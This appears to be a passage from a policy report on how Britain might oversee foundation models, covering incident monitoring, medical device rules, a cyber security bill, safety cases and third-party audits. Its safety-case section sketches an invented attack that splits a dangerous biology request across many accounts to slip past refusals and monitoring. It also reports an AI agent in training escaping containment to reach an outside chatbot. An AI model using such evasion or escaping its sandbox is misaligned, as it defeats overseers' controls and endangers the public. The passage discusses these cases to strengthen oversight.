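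| Complaints | Deployer and product maker | Users and suppliers to maker | No fixed time, but the maker must have a process for investigating them |
| Periodic safety reports | Product maker | Maker to regulator on request | For the lowest-risk devices, within 3 years of launch and at least every 3 years after that |
| Re-testing after updates | The developer knows what changed; the product maker knows what to test | Maker keeps its risk analysis up to date | No fixed time |
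| Restriction or withdrawal | Host, developer or product maker, whichever controls access | Maker to regulator and users | As soon as possible |

Usage monitoring relies on records of what people ask a model and how it responds. A developer that hosts its own model can run a smaller program over these records to flag possible misuse, such as repeated requests for help with a nerve agent. Staff then review the flagged conversations and can ban the account. The developer can also sort conversations by subject to learn what people use the model for without reading each one. The developer sees much less when business customers have paid for confidentiality, and nothing when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

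Incident reports are meant to carry information from the person who saw the harm to someone who can explain it, and then to a regulator who can warn others. A useful report would give the model version, what the user asked for, what the system did and which tools it could use. Near misses are worth reporting because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

A complaint channel lets people report errors that professionals miss, which matters because the patient may be the only person who knows that a note is wrong. But patients often don't know that a surgery has used AI, and those who do may not know where to complain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. Stein and colleagues suggest an ombudsman who would take complaints about AI from the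 public. The ombudsman could pass a complaint about a wrong dose to the MHRA and one about leaked data to the ICO, and would notice if both involved the same model.

Periodic safety reports make it possible to compare error rates. If one product makes 40 serious errors in two million notes and another makes 30 in 500,000, the first has more errors, but the second has three times the error rate, at 60 per million notes against 20. A regulator that received only incident reports would investigate the wrong product. Periodic reports therefore need to include how much people used the system and, ideally, whether the company changed how it counted errors.

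When a developer updates a model, the product maker can compare the old and new versions on the same set of test cases. The London company might keep 5,000 recorded consultations to use as tests, including every one that has caused trouble. Developers sometimes alter models without saying so, and the company can run the comparison only if the developer announces the change. Ideally the developer would give notice and keep the old version running for a few weeks, so that the company could stay on it if the new one did worse. The company would then tell the regulator about any serious new fault, and the developer would tell its other customers.

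Orders to restrict or withdraw a product are for when a warning isn't enough. A regulator might require a developer to switch off one ability, such as web browsing, go back to an earlier version, limit access to vetted users or take the model down. A developer that hosts its own model can do any of these quickly. For an open-weight model, a regulator can at most tell cloud hosts to stop offering it. The MHRA can suspend the supply of a dangerous medical device, but nobody in Britain has a general power to suspend a foundation model. In October, Narayan told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have given ministers "last-resort"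 powers in AI emergencies.

### How the medical device rules work

*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) require each manufacturer to run a surveillance system from the day the first device goes on sale or into service until the last one reaches the end of its life. The system must be proportionate to the risk, and the manufacturer must write a plan for collecting reports of incidents, complaints and users' experience, and for monitoring similar devices, including those sold abroad.

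The definition of an incident covers malfunctions, but also designs or instructions that fail to let people use the device safely, and wrong diagnostic results that inform treatment. An incident is serious if it "led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health, so near misses can count as serious.

Suppose the London company adds a feature that recommends doses, which makes its software a medical device. On 1 March the surgery tells the company that the software recommended ten times the right dose of a heart drug, and that a pharmacist noticed in time. Nobody was hurt, but the error could have killed the patient, so it is a serious incident. The company must report it as soon as it establishes that the software caused the error or may reasonably have done so, and no later than 16 March. If the patient had died,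 or had become seriously ill in a way nobody anticipated, the deadline would have been 11 March. If the fault had threatened the health of a large number of people and needed prompt action, the deadline would have been 3 March.

In this first report, the company gives its preliminary view of the cause and describes what it has done so far. It then investigates and sends a final report with its methods and conclusions. The regulator can also open its own investigation. In the meantime, the company must tell the regulator before examining the device in a way that alters it and could spoil the evidence.

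Before correcting or recalling the software, the company normally sends the regulator its plan and a draft of its notice to users, though it can act first in an emergency. The notice must identify the affected devices, explain the risk and tell users what to do. The company must then provide evidence that the correction worked. If it corrects the same product abroad but not in Great Britain, it must tell the regulator why. A similar duty on AI developers would be useful to a country that imports its models, because a developer that switched off a feature in California after an accident would have to explain why it had left the feature on in Great Britain.

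The rules also cover faults that look trivial individually. The maker must choose in advance a statistical method for deciding when incidents have become significantly more frequent or severe. This suits AI well, because language models make small mistakes every day and a regulator would be overwhelmed by reports of each one. The method would still pick up a doubling of wrong doses in the week after an update.

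These rules would need some changes to work for foundation models. They put the duty on the device maker, and the deadline runs from when the maker becomes aware of the incident, so it may never start if the surgery doesn't report the incident. The maker in this example also doesn't control the underlying model. It has to explain what caused an error, but the cause may be a change made by a developer in California, which has no duty under the regulations to help. The developer could replace the model during the investigation. A British law based on these rules would have to require developers to answer product makers' questions about incidents within a fixed time and to keep the version of the model involved.

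Riskier devices also need a certificate before sale from an approved body, an organisation that the government authorises to assess them. That body must consider whether any later corrective action affects the certificate. So the device rules are good evidence that Britain can write detailed monitoring duties into law, but they don't show that monitoring is enough without a check before sale.

### Joining up the data

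Each company in the supply chain could monitor its own part well and still not see the whole problem. The cloud host knows that thousands of surgeries use a model, but not whether the model's notes are right. A surgery that finds a wrong note can't tell whether other surgeries have had the same problem. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to connect three kinds of information.

The first kind usually comes from hosts and describes where companies have built a model into their products. It includes how much people use the model, in which industries and regions, and how often the service fails. Product makers hold the second kind, which covers how people use each product (for help with a CV or with their mental health, for example) and how much the system can do on its own with tools such as a web browser. The third kind covers incidents and wider effects on society, and comes from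 reports, surveys and economic statistics.

Suppose the MHRA receives seven reports of wrong doses in a fortnight, from four products. Each looks like an ordinary fault on its own. The product makers' records show that all seven errors happened when a patient mentioned two drugs with similar names. The host's records show that all four products run on the same model, which changed on the first day of the fortnight, and that 900 other surgeries use it. Together, the records give the regulator a likely cause and a list of people to warn.

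Stein and colleagues propose that governments begin at low cost by collecting public reports of AI harm. Governments could then ask companies for particular figures and combine the incident records of existing regulators. Voluntary requests are quick and flexible, but they depend on goodwill, and the companies that answer may not be typical. Britain already has a precedent for compulsory requests in the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply data. A new law could give an AI regulator a similar power.

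Such a collection would carry risks. People type personal details into chatbots, so officials should normally ask for totals, or for conversations that users have agreed to share. Figures on how much each industry uses a model could show a competitor where to sell, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Complete secrecy is also risky, because it can lead a regulator to put a company's business ahead of public safety. Stein and colleagues also warn that monitoring paid for by industry can be poor unless the incentives are right.

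Open-weight models are the hardest to monitor. A large cloud company that hosts one can supply the same figures as for any other model, but nobody has those figures when thousands of people run it at home. A regulator would then have to start by investigating the harm, for instance by asking hospitals and banks that were attacked which models they found had been used.

The proposal is a position paper, and it says that the effectiveness of different kinds of monitoring still needs research. Its main contribution is to show which company to ask for what. The UK could test the idea in one industry, such as GP software, before asking Parliament for powers over the whole economy.

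### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain has come closest to compulsory monitoring of AI in a bill on cyber security, the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The government introduced it in November 2025 to protect services that people rely on daily. The bill would extend the 2018 regulations on network security, which already cover essential services such as energy and drinking water. In a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government listed the main additions as large data centres, companies that manage big flows of electricity to smart appliances, and firms that run other organisations' IT.

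The bill's general reporting duty would set much shorter deadlines than the one for medical devices. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), an organisation would have to send its regulator a basic notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. The duty would also cover significant breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. After reporting an incident, data centres and certain IT and digital firms would have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what had happened.

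An AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers could trigger such a report, but the report might not explain much about the agent. The hospital would know that someone had got in, but a developer abroad might hold the records of what the agent was doing. In *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, Howse (2026) reported that parliamentarians complained in July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill.

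The government responded in October. On the 12th, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how to investigate AI incidents so that others could learn from them. He also said that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. Neither document specified who would have to report a near miss, or how soon. The following month, the Commons committee called for compulsory incident reports, which suggests that it did not think the matter settled.

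A week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled its clause on AI agents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the clause as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith, a critic, puts more weight on the powers of inspection and testing, and adds that ministers could make developers test their own models and could impose sanctions on those that refuse. The two descriptions can both be right, since understanding an incident may well require access to the model involved.

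The bill protects essential services, so a developer could come under it if one of those services depended on its model, but not merely for having made a powerful one. Smith gives the example of an energy company or data centre that uses a model, or builds on an open-weight one. The developer could then fall within the bill as a critical supplier, which is roughly a company whose failure could seriously disrupt the service. If no essential service used the model, its developer would not be covered in this way, even if criminals found the model very useful. This makes sense in a law about hospitals and power stations, but it leaves out much of what an AI safety law would cover. Developers of open-weight models could also fall within the bill without realising it, because they may not know that a British power company has downloaded their work.

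The government would set much of the detail later, in regulations written after consulting industry. These would need to settle which AI systems and companies the duties cover, what counts as a reportable incident and how quickly a developer must report it. Until the regulations exist, nobody can say whether the clause will create a serious monitoring regime or a power that ministers seldom use. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause because the government introduced it at the last main stage for amendments. Regulations won't fully make up for that lack of scrutiny, since Parliament can normally only accept or reject them, not amend them. But detailed rules for AI agents written into an Act in 2026 could be out of date by 2028.

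The bill had not become law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

A related government amendment would limit sharing information with other countries to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most leading Western developers are based in these countries. The list excludes China, where many of the best open-weight models come from, so a warning about a flaw in one of those models might have to reach its developer by another route.

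### Are users the test subjects?

Monitoring raises a moral problem because somebody has to be harmed, or nearly harmed, before there is anything to report. People who join a drug trial learn about the risks and can refuse, but a patient who comes in about a cough has not agreed to help a company find out how often its software gets a dose wrong.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that some of this is unavoidable. In the earlier calculation, the software passed a test on 10,000 consultations and still made two dangerous errors a day in use. A regulator that had approved it would have exposed the same patients to the same errors, and if it then stopped monitoring, it would have learned nothing from them. But this reply applies only to faults too rare for a reasonable test to find, so it doesn't excuse a developer that skips cheap tests because its customers will find the faults for free.

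The better reply is to release the model in stages. The London company might first run its software alongside a human note-taker, so that a wrong dose never reaches a patient's record. Next, 20 surgeries could use it for a month. Patients would be told about the trial and could decline, and a doctor would check every note. If errors stayed below a limit set in advance, the company would expand to 200 surgeries and then to everyone. If errors rose above the limit, it would stop, correct the fault and repeat the stage. Foundation model developers can do something similar by giving a model to vetted partners before the public. They can also stage a release by model size, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released four increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 between February and November while watching for misuse.

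Releasing the software in stages protects people well from common faults but only partly from rare ones. Twenty surgeries with 100 consultations a day produce about 60,000 in a month. If the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 consultations, the trial will produce about 60 errors, and the company will know within days that something is wrong. If the rate is one in 100,000, the trial has only a 45% chance of containing even one. A group of 200 surgeries would almost certainly have several such errors in the same month, but ten times as many patients would take part.

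Staged release does less against deliberate misuse. A vetted group of doctors will not include someone who wants to attack a hospital, and that person can wait for the general release. Developers can reduce this gap by inviting security experts to act as attackers in the early stages, though this amounts to more testing before release. Slow harms, such as doctors losing the habit of checking doses themselves, may take longer to appear than any company is willing to wait. Staging hardly works for models with open weights, because one member of the first group can copy the model and publish it.

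If the developer decides when to move to the next stage, commercial pressure will push it to widen access quickly, especially when a rival has just launched. A regulator could instead require the developer to report the results of each stage and wait a week or two before going further, and could object if the errors exceeded the agreed limit. Each stage would then end in a small approval decision, but the regulator could base it on evidence from real use.

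## The case for a continuing legal duty to show safety

A staged release, with a regulator able to object at each stage, already combines approval with monitoring. Supporters of a continuing duty think British safety law found a better way to combine them decades ago. In offshore oil and nuclear power, the law sets a goal and lets the operator decide how to meet it. The operator must explain its methods in writing before it starts, follow them, and keep the explanation accurate until the site closes. Supporters argue that a foundation model should likewise be checked both before and after release, because the developer's duty to show that the model is safe should never lapse.

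### Goals instead of instructions

Until the 1970s, British workplace safety law consisted largely of detailed instructions, such as which parts of a machine an employer had to fence. In 1972, a committee under Lord Robens concluded that there was too much law of this kind and that it encouraged employers to treat safety as the inspector's job. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 introduced general duties instead. Employers must protect their workers, and members of the public affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act lets employers choose the precautions, but an employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

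The phrase has had a settled meaning since a 1949 court case about a miner's death. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 100 people by 0.1 percentage points. Over 20 years it would save two lives on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £4 million, and an operator that refused to pay £5 million for the valve would probably lose in court. If the valve cost £100 million, the operator would probably win.

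Nobody can do that sum for a frontier model, because nobody knows the probabilities and the harm may have no upper limit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the risk look infinite. They think the rule about gross disproportion eases the problem, but it is hard to see how, since no precaution is disproportionate to an infinite harm. In practice, inspectors usually start by asking what competent firms in the industry already do, which suits AI better. Once one developer has shown that it can halt a research run within a minute, its rivals will struggle to argue that they can't reasonably do the same.

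The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does not already impose a continuing duty to show that foundation models are safe, because it deals with risks from work in Great Britain and most developers train their models elsewhere.

### Platforms and reactors

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues record. The offshore industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea oil platform started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every operator be required to submit a safety case for its platform. It also recommended moving enforcement from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive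 (HSE). Regulations followed in 1992. The table lists the main stages under the offshore rules, which ministers have since revised, and when each might arise for a foundation model.

| Stage | What the operator does | What the regulator does | Equivalent for a foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Describes the planned platform | Comments while changes are still cheap | Before a large training run |
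| Before operation | Submits the safety case, normally six months ahead | Questions it, then accepts or refuses it | Before staff use the model, and again before release |
| Operation | Follows the safety case and has independent specialists check critical equipment | Inspects the platform and can order work to stop | While people use the model |
| Major change | Revises the safety case | Accepts or refuses the revision before the change | A new tool, a new dangerous ability or a weaker safeguard |
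| Review | Reconsiders the whole case at least every five years | Reads a summary and can demand a review sooner | Every few months, or after a serious incident |
| Dismantling | Revises the case to cover the work | Accepts or refuses the revision | Withdrawing the model and securing its weights |

Nuclear operators go through a similar sequence under their site licences, with a full review roughly every ten years.

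This system includes an approval gate, because a platform can't start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. A country can therefore have both a gate and monitoring. The system leaves more to the operator than American approval of medical devices does, because the operator chooses its own methods and has to defend them. Acceptance also doesn't protect the operator if its safety case turns out to be wrong, since the general duties in the 1974 Act still apply.

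AI would need much shorter review intervals. A five-year review would come after most models had left the market, so events such as an update or an incident would have to trigger most revisions. Parliament has adapted safety cases to a new setting before. After the Grenfell Tower fire, it required those responsible for high-rise residential buildings in England to prepare them.

### Building a safety case

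A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is safe and in what circumstances. The evidence consists of test results, records and other facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people new to the method often leave it out. Feakins and colleagues found this mistake in a published example for AI, which claimed that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyber-attack and then gave evidence without an argument. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the supporting claims branching below it, so that a reader can see what depends on what.

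A developer that hosts a model might claim that it gives a person without scientific training no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Without a number for "meaningful", no evidence could disprove the claim. The developer and the regulator might agree on a set of harmless laboratory tasks that use similar skills. The claim would then hold only if the model raised the share of novices who complete the tasks by no more than five percentage points, compared with novices who have only the internet.

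Feakins and colleagues work through a case on weapons that divides the controls into three periods: development, deployment and after deployment. The same division can be applied here, using invented figures.

- During development, the company removed detailed material on dangerous pathogens from the training data. As evidence, it offers a trial with the model's refusals switched off. Of 200 novices with only the internet, 10 completed the tasks; of 200 who also had the model, 12 did.
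- At deployment, the model refuses dangerous requests. Specialists spent 1,000 hours trying to get round the refusals and never obtained a complete answer.
- After deployment, staff look for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. When testers planted 100 suspicious conversations, staff found 96.

In the trial, the model raised the success rate by one percentage point, from 5% to 6%, but with groups of this size the 95% margin of error is about four and a half points either way. The true increase could be as high as five and a half points, which would more than double the success rate and break the agreed limit. The developer therefore can't rely on the trial alone. It also argues that a novice would have to get past the model's refusals and then escape notice. It lists its assumptions, including that nobody steals the model and that misuse will be visible within a single account.

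Four months after release, a university team reports a way round the safeguards. The team split one dangerous request into 60 innocent questions, spread them over a dozen accounts and had another model combine the answers. The refusals failed because each question looked harmless, and the monitoring failed because staff examined one account at a time. Both safeguards depended on the false assumption that a dangerous request would be recognisable from a single question or account. That leaves only the trial, which did not rule out a serious increase.

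The developer can no longer honestly make its claim. It would have to tell the regulator, restrict advanced biology to vetted users and start comparing conversations across accounts. It would then repeat the tests and submit a revised case. Without a safety case, the developer might have blocked only that one trick. The written argument makes it easier to see that two of the developer's three protections have failed.

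A developer that had released a model's weights could revise its safety case, but it could not change the copies people had already downloaded. The safety case would therefore have to hold from the day of release for anything users might later do to the model, including removing its refusals. Few developers could show that a model with seriously dangerous knowledge would be safe under those conditions.

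### What AISI and the developers do now

AISI began researching safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since published outlines of two main kinds. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing even if it tries. In a "control" case, the developer accepts that the model might be able to, and argues that monitoring and restrictions would stop it. Inability cases become harder to write as models improve, so developers will have to rely more on control cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

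Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think much of this work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They mainly object that it concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices that engineers made throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is only one step in showing that. An AI safety case that begins after training can show little more than that the developer looked for problems and didn't find any. Their criticism is persuasive, although AI developers often can't say which choice in training produced a particular behaviour, while aircraft engineers understand why a fan blade breaks.

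OpenAI has moved some way towards the older method. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

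In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's practice. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the main protections change as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Staff then use the model with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so its behaviour matters more. After release, investigators also look for misuse across several accounts, which the developer in the invented example had failed to do.

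The incident that made OpenAI pause training on 20 September shows why a safety case needs testing against events. An agent in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the work. The incident would have been consistent with a claim that the company could detect such behaviour, but would have contradicted a claim that it could stop it promptly, and a regulator would have wanted to know what had changed. OpenAI now says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

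However, the managers with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and its November document gives the British government no right to see or reject a safety case.

### A regulator that starts with principles

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether developers comply with any future regulation. For that to work, the law would have to set duties that a safety case could address. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, proposed three such duties for the UK. Developers of the most advanced models would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and the companies that build on their models. An independent regulator would enforce these duties. AISI would stay separate and advise the regulator, much as the National Cyber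 Security Centre advises on computer security, because AISI's research depends on developers' cooperation, and they might cooperate less if it could punish them.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest setting the training computation threshold at 10^26 operations, or at a tenth of the computation used for the largest model at the time. A relative threshold would rise with the technology, but it could release an older model from the duties only because newer models used more computation.

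To reduce the risk that companies leave the UK market, Ritchie and colleagues would base the duties on commitments that developers have already made. OpenAI's new practice supports this approach, because a British law could require a document that the company already intends to write. But a company willing to write a safety case for its own managers may still object to submitting one to a foreign official who can reject it. Ritchie and colleagues also expect most of the economic benefit of AI to come from its widespread use, which rules for a few developers need not prevent.

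General duties create uncertainty for developers, but detailed rules can go out of date within months. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the law at first mostly state principles, such as that frontier models should be safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them. The government would urgently build up the regulator's expertise, and the regulator would add specific rules as people learned which methods worked.

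Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this plan and accept that more detailed rules might be better if those assumptions turn out to be false. They assume, for instance, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that developers are best placed to invent safety methods but their interests differ from the public's. The events of 2026 mostly support these assumptions. OpenAI's models broke out of a test through a flaw that no rule would have named, and the company then devised better ways to contain them. But some practices now look specific enough to become rules, such as pausing a run when nobody answers an urgent alert.

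Safety engineers may resist the later steps. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because the method depends on fitting each argument to a particular system. Offshore law avoids this problem by combining fixed requirements for some matters with a safety case for the whole platform. A British AI law could likewise require automatic pauses and still make the developer show that the whole model was safe.

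The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has suggested a statutory duty to prevent harm, and developers could also use safety cases to show that they were meeting it.

### Nimrod

The most serious objection is that a safety case is written to persuade. The developer starts with the conclusion it needs and collects support for it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

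On 2 September 2006, for example, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a very hot air duct. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

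*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards it had identified open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ supported the result without checking it properly. When a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody took it as a reason to question the safety case.

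AI developers could easily repeat these mistakes. A company might assume that its new model is safe because its last five caused no disaster. It can also use a language model to draft a thousand fluent pages overnight, which makes persuasive paperwork easier to produce than ever.

Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, and to come from people who knew the aircraft well. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. The ministry rejected risk cases, but a regulator could get much of the same benefit by making developers list the strongest evidence against their own claims. It could also make a named director sign the safety case, with penalties for misleading statements.

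The Nimrod case also lacked a strong outside regulator. The Ministry of Defence bought and flew the aircraft, and also decided whether they were fit to fly. The government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010, though it remained within the ministry. Nimrod is therefore strong evidence against letting developers approve their own safety cases, as OpenAI now does, but weaker evidence against a system in which an independent regulator can reject them.

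But such a regulator needs people who can find the weak point in an argument. Schuett and colleagues plausibly assume that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules for it, but judging still requires expertise. In the biological weapons example, an official who only checked that all three kinds of evidence were present would have accepted the case. A good reviewer would have asked what could defeat the refusals and the monitoring together, and had AISI try it.

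HSE set up a specialist offshore division in 1991, before the first platform safety cases arrived. A British AI regulator could also recruit early, practise on safety cases that developers submitted voluntarily and borrow specialists from AISI. It would also have to give its reviewers enough time and protect them when they refused a case, because expertise alone wasn't enough at QinetiQ. To challenge a safety case, the regulator could use outside specialists like those who already work inside developers, provided that the developer couldn't choose which parts they read. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first organisations to examine the company's models and safeguards from within.

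## The case for independent auditors and certification

The outside specialists now working inside OpenAI belong to a new profession. Supporters of independent auditing want that profession to do most of the checking of foundation models, at the companies' expense. They think a market of competent assessors would give the public most of the benefit of regulation, sooner and more cheaply than a large new regulator could.

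A regulator has to recruit scarce specialists on public sector pay, and if ten companies apply in the same month, most of them have to wait. Audit firms can compete for staff and expand when demand rises. The same firm could test a model before release, test it again after each major update and investigate a serious incident. It could also check the Leeds surgery's note-taking software as well as the model underneath. Because the main standards are international, one report may satisfy customers in several countries, which gives an American developer less reason to avoid Britain.

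*Going pro* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, uses car safety to show what a market can do. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959. The company waived its patent rights and ran crash tests that showed how well the belt worked, and other carmakers adopted it. But legislation was still needed, and British drivers did not have to wear a belt until 1983. In the same industry, Volkswagen fitted software that made its diesel engines look cleaner in tests.

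### Standards, certifiers and UKAS

Britain already has a system for independent checking, built for other industries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that experts from many countries have agreed. BSI, the national standards body, represents the UK at ISO and publishes British standards. Certification bodies, many of them private companies, inspect clients against a standard, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses the certification bodies. BSI also sells certification against standards it helped to write, though UKAS assesses it as well as its competitors.

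The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including leadership, risk management and continual improvement. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists two more standards for the certifiers themselves, one for certifying any management system and another, ISO/IEC 42006, that adds requirements for AI. A certifier may not also advise the same client on managing AI, data protection or risk, according to the text of ISO/IEC 42006 in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) used by India's accreditation board, NABCB.

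In September 2025, UKAS named seven certification bodies that were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more were applying. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to be accredited, and warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers, with which it competes. ISOQAR had also been accredited by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

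An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives very little evidence about any particular model. If the London company had one, the surgery would know that the company had a process for managing risk, but not how often its software got a dose wrong. Somebody would have to examine the model to find that out. An auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that a company could meet some of the requirements "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

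### One audit, from contract to report

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1% of attempts to make its hosted model write working attack software succeed. A bank considering the model asks for independent evidence, so the developer hires an audit firm.

The audit contract specifies the claim being tested, the exact version of the model, what counts as a success, the auditor's access and who will see the report. The fee should not depend on the result. The auditor needs the right to publish its conclusion, because otherwise the developer could suppress an unfavourable report and try another firm.

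The auditor starts by reviewing documents. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what an auditor may need to see: the limits of the system's intended use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and the records of how the company governs it. From the change records, the auditor can tell whether the developer has altered the model since testing it. From the training data, the auditor could find that the developer had trained the model on the test questions, which would invalidate the scores.

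The auditor then tests the model. With an ordinary customer's access, it can send requests and count how many attacks succeed. If three of 600 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 0.5%, which is under the limit. But with so few attempts, the true rate could be as high as 1.3% at the usual 95% confidence, so the auditor can't support the claim. If ten of 2,000 attempts succeed, the measured rate is the same, but the upper bound falls to about 0.85% and the claim holds for attacks of that kind. A developer can therefore prevent a clear answer, without hiding anything, by restricting how many requests the auditor can send.

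To test the model without its safeguards, an auditor needs more access than a customer has. The developer has to either switch off the filters for the auditor or let the auditor examine the model's parameters, which the government calls "white box" access.

The developer sees a draft, corrects factual errors and perhaps repairs a weakness. The auditor repeats the affected tests and reports both results. In its final report, the auditor should state which version it examined, what it could not see and whether the evidence supports the claim. It must be free to conclude "We did not have enough access to decide", and the bank should treat that conclusion as a warning.

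Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Training data can contain personal information, and theft of the model's parameters would be very damaging. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, have piloted secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where outsiders can run tests without taking a copy of the model. Enclaves help with theft and privacy, but they don't help when a developer is unwilling to let outsiders examine its model.

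### The September 2025 roadmap

The government wrote its roadmap largely as a plan for economic growth. It valued the UK's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. It also estimated that there were 161 UK-based assurance firms, without explaining how the two counts relate. Groves and colleagues put the number of specialists at around 80. Independent assessors are only a small part of the market, so the £1.01 billion figure does not measure the size of the auditing trade.

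The government thinks that if it removes barriers to the use of AI, the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement from BCS, the professional body for IT, repeats that forecast. It also quotes a director of techUK, the industry's trade body, who expects the market to grow six-fold over a decade, which would bring it to about £6 billion. Neither figure is a safe basis for policy, since both depend on customers who mostly have no duty to buy.

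The government compared three ways to raise the quality of assurance.

| Route | What a customer could rely on | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | The assessor's skills and conduct | Helps firms prove that their staff are competent | Needs training and qualifications that barely exist |
| Certify processes | A method, such as a bias audit | Makes services more consistent | Slow, costly and hard to update |
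| Accredit firms | The firm's competence and impartiality | Gives firms a mark that other countries recognise | Too few standards to assess firms against |

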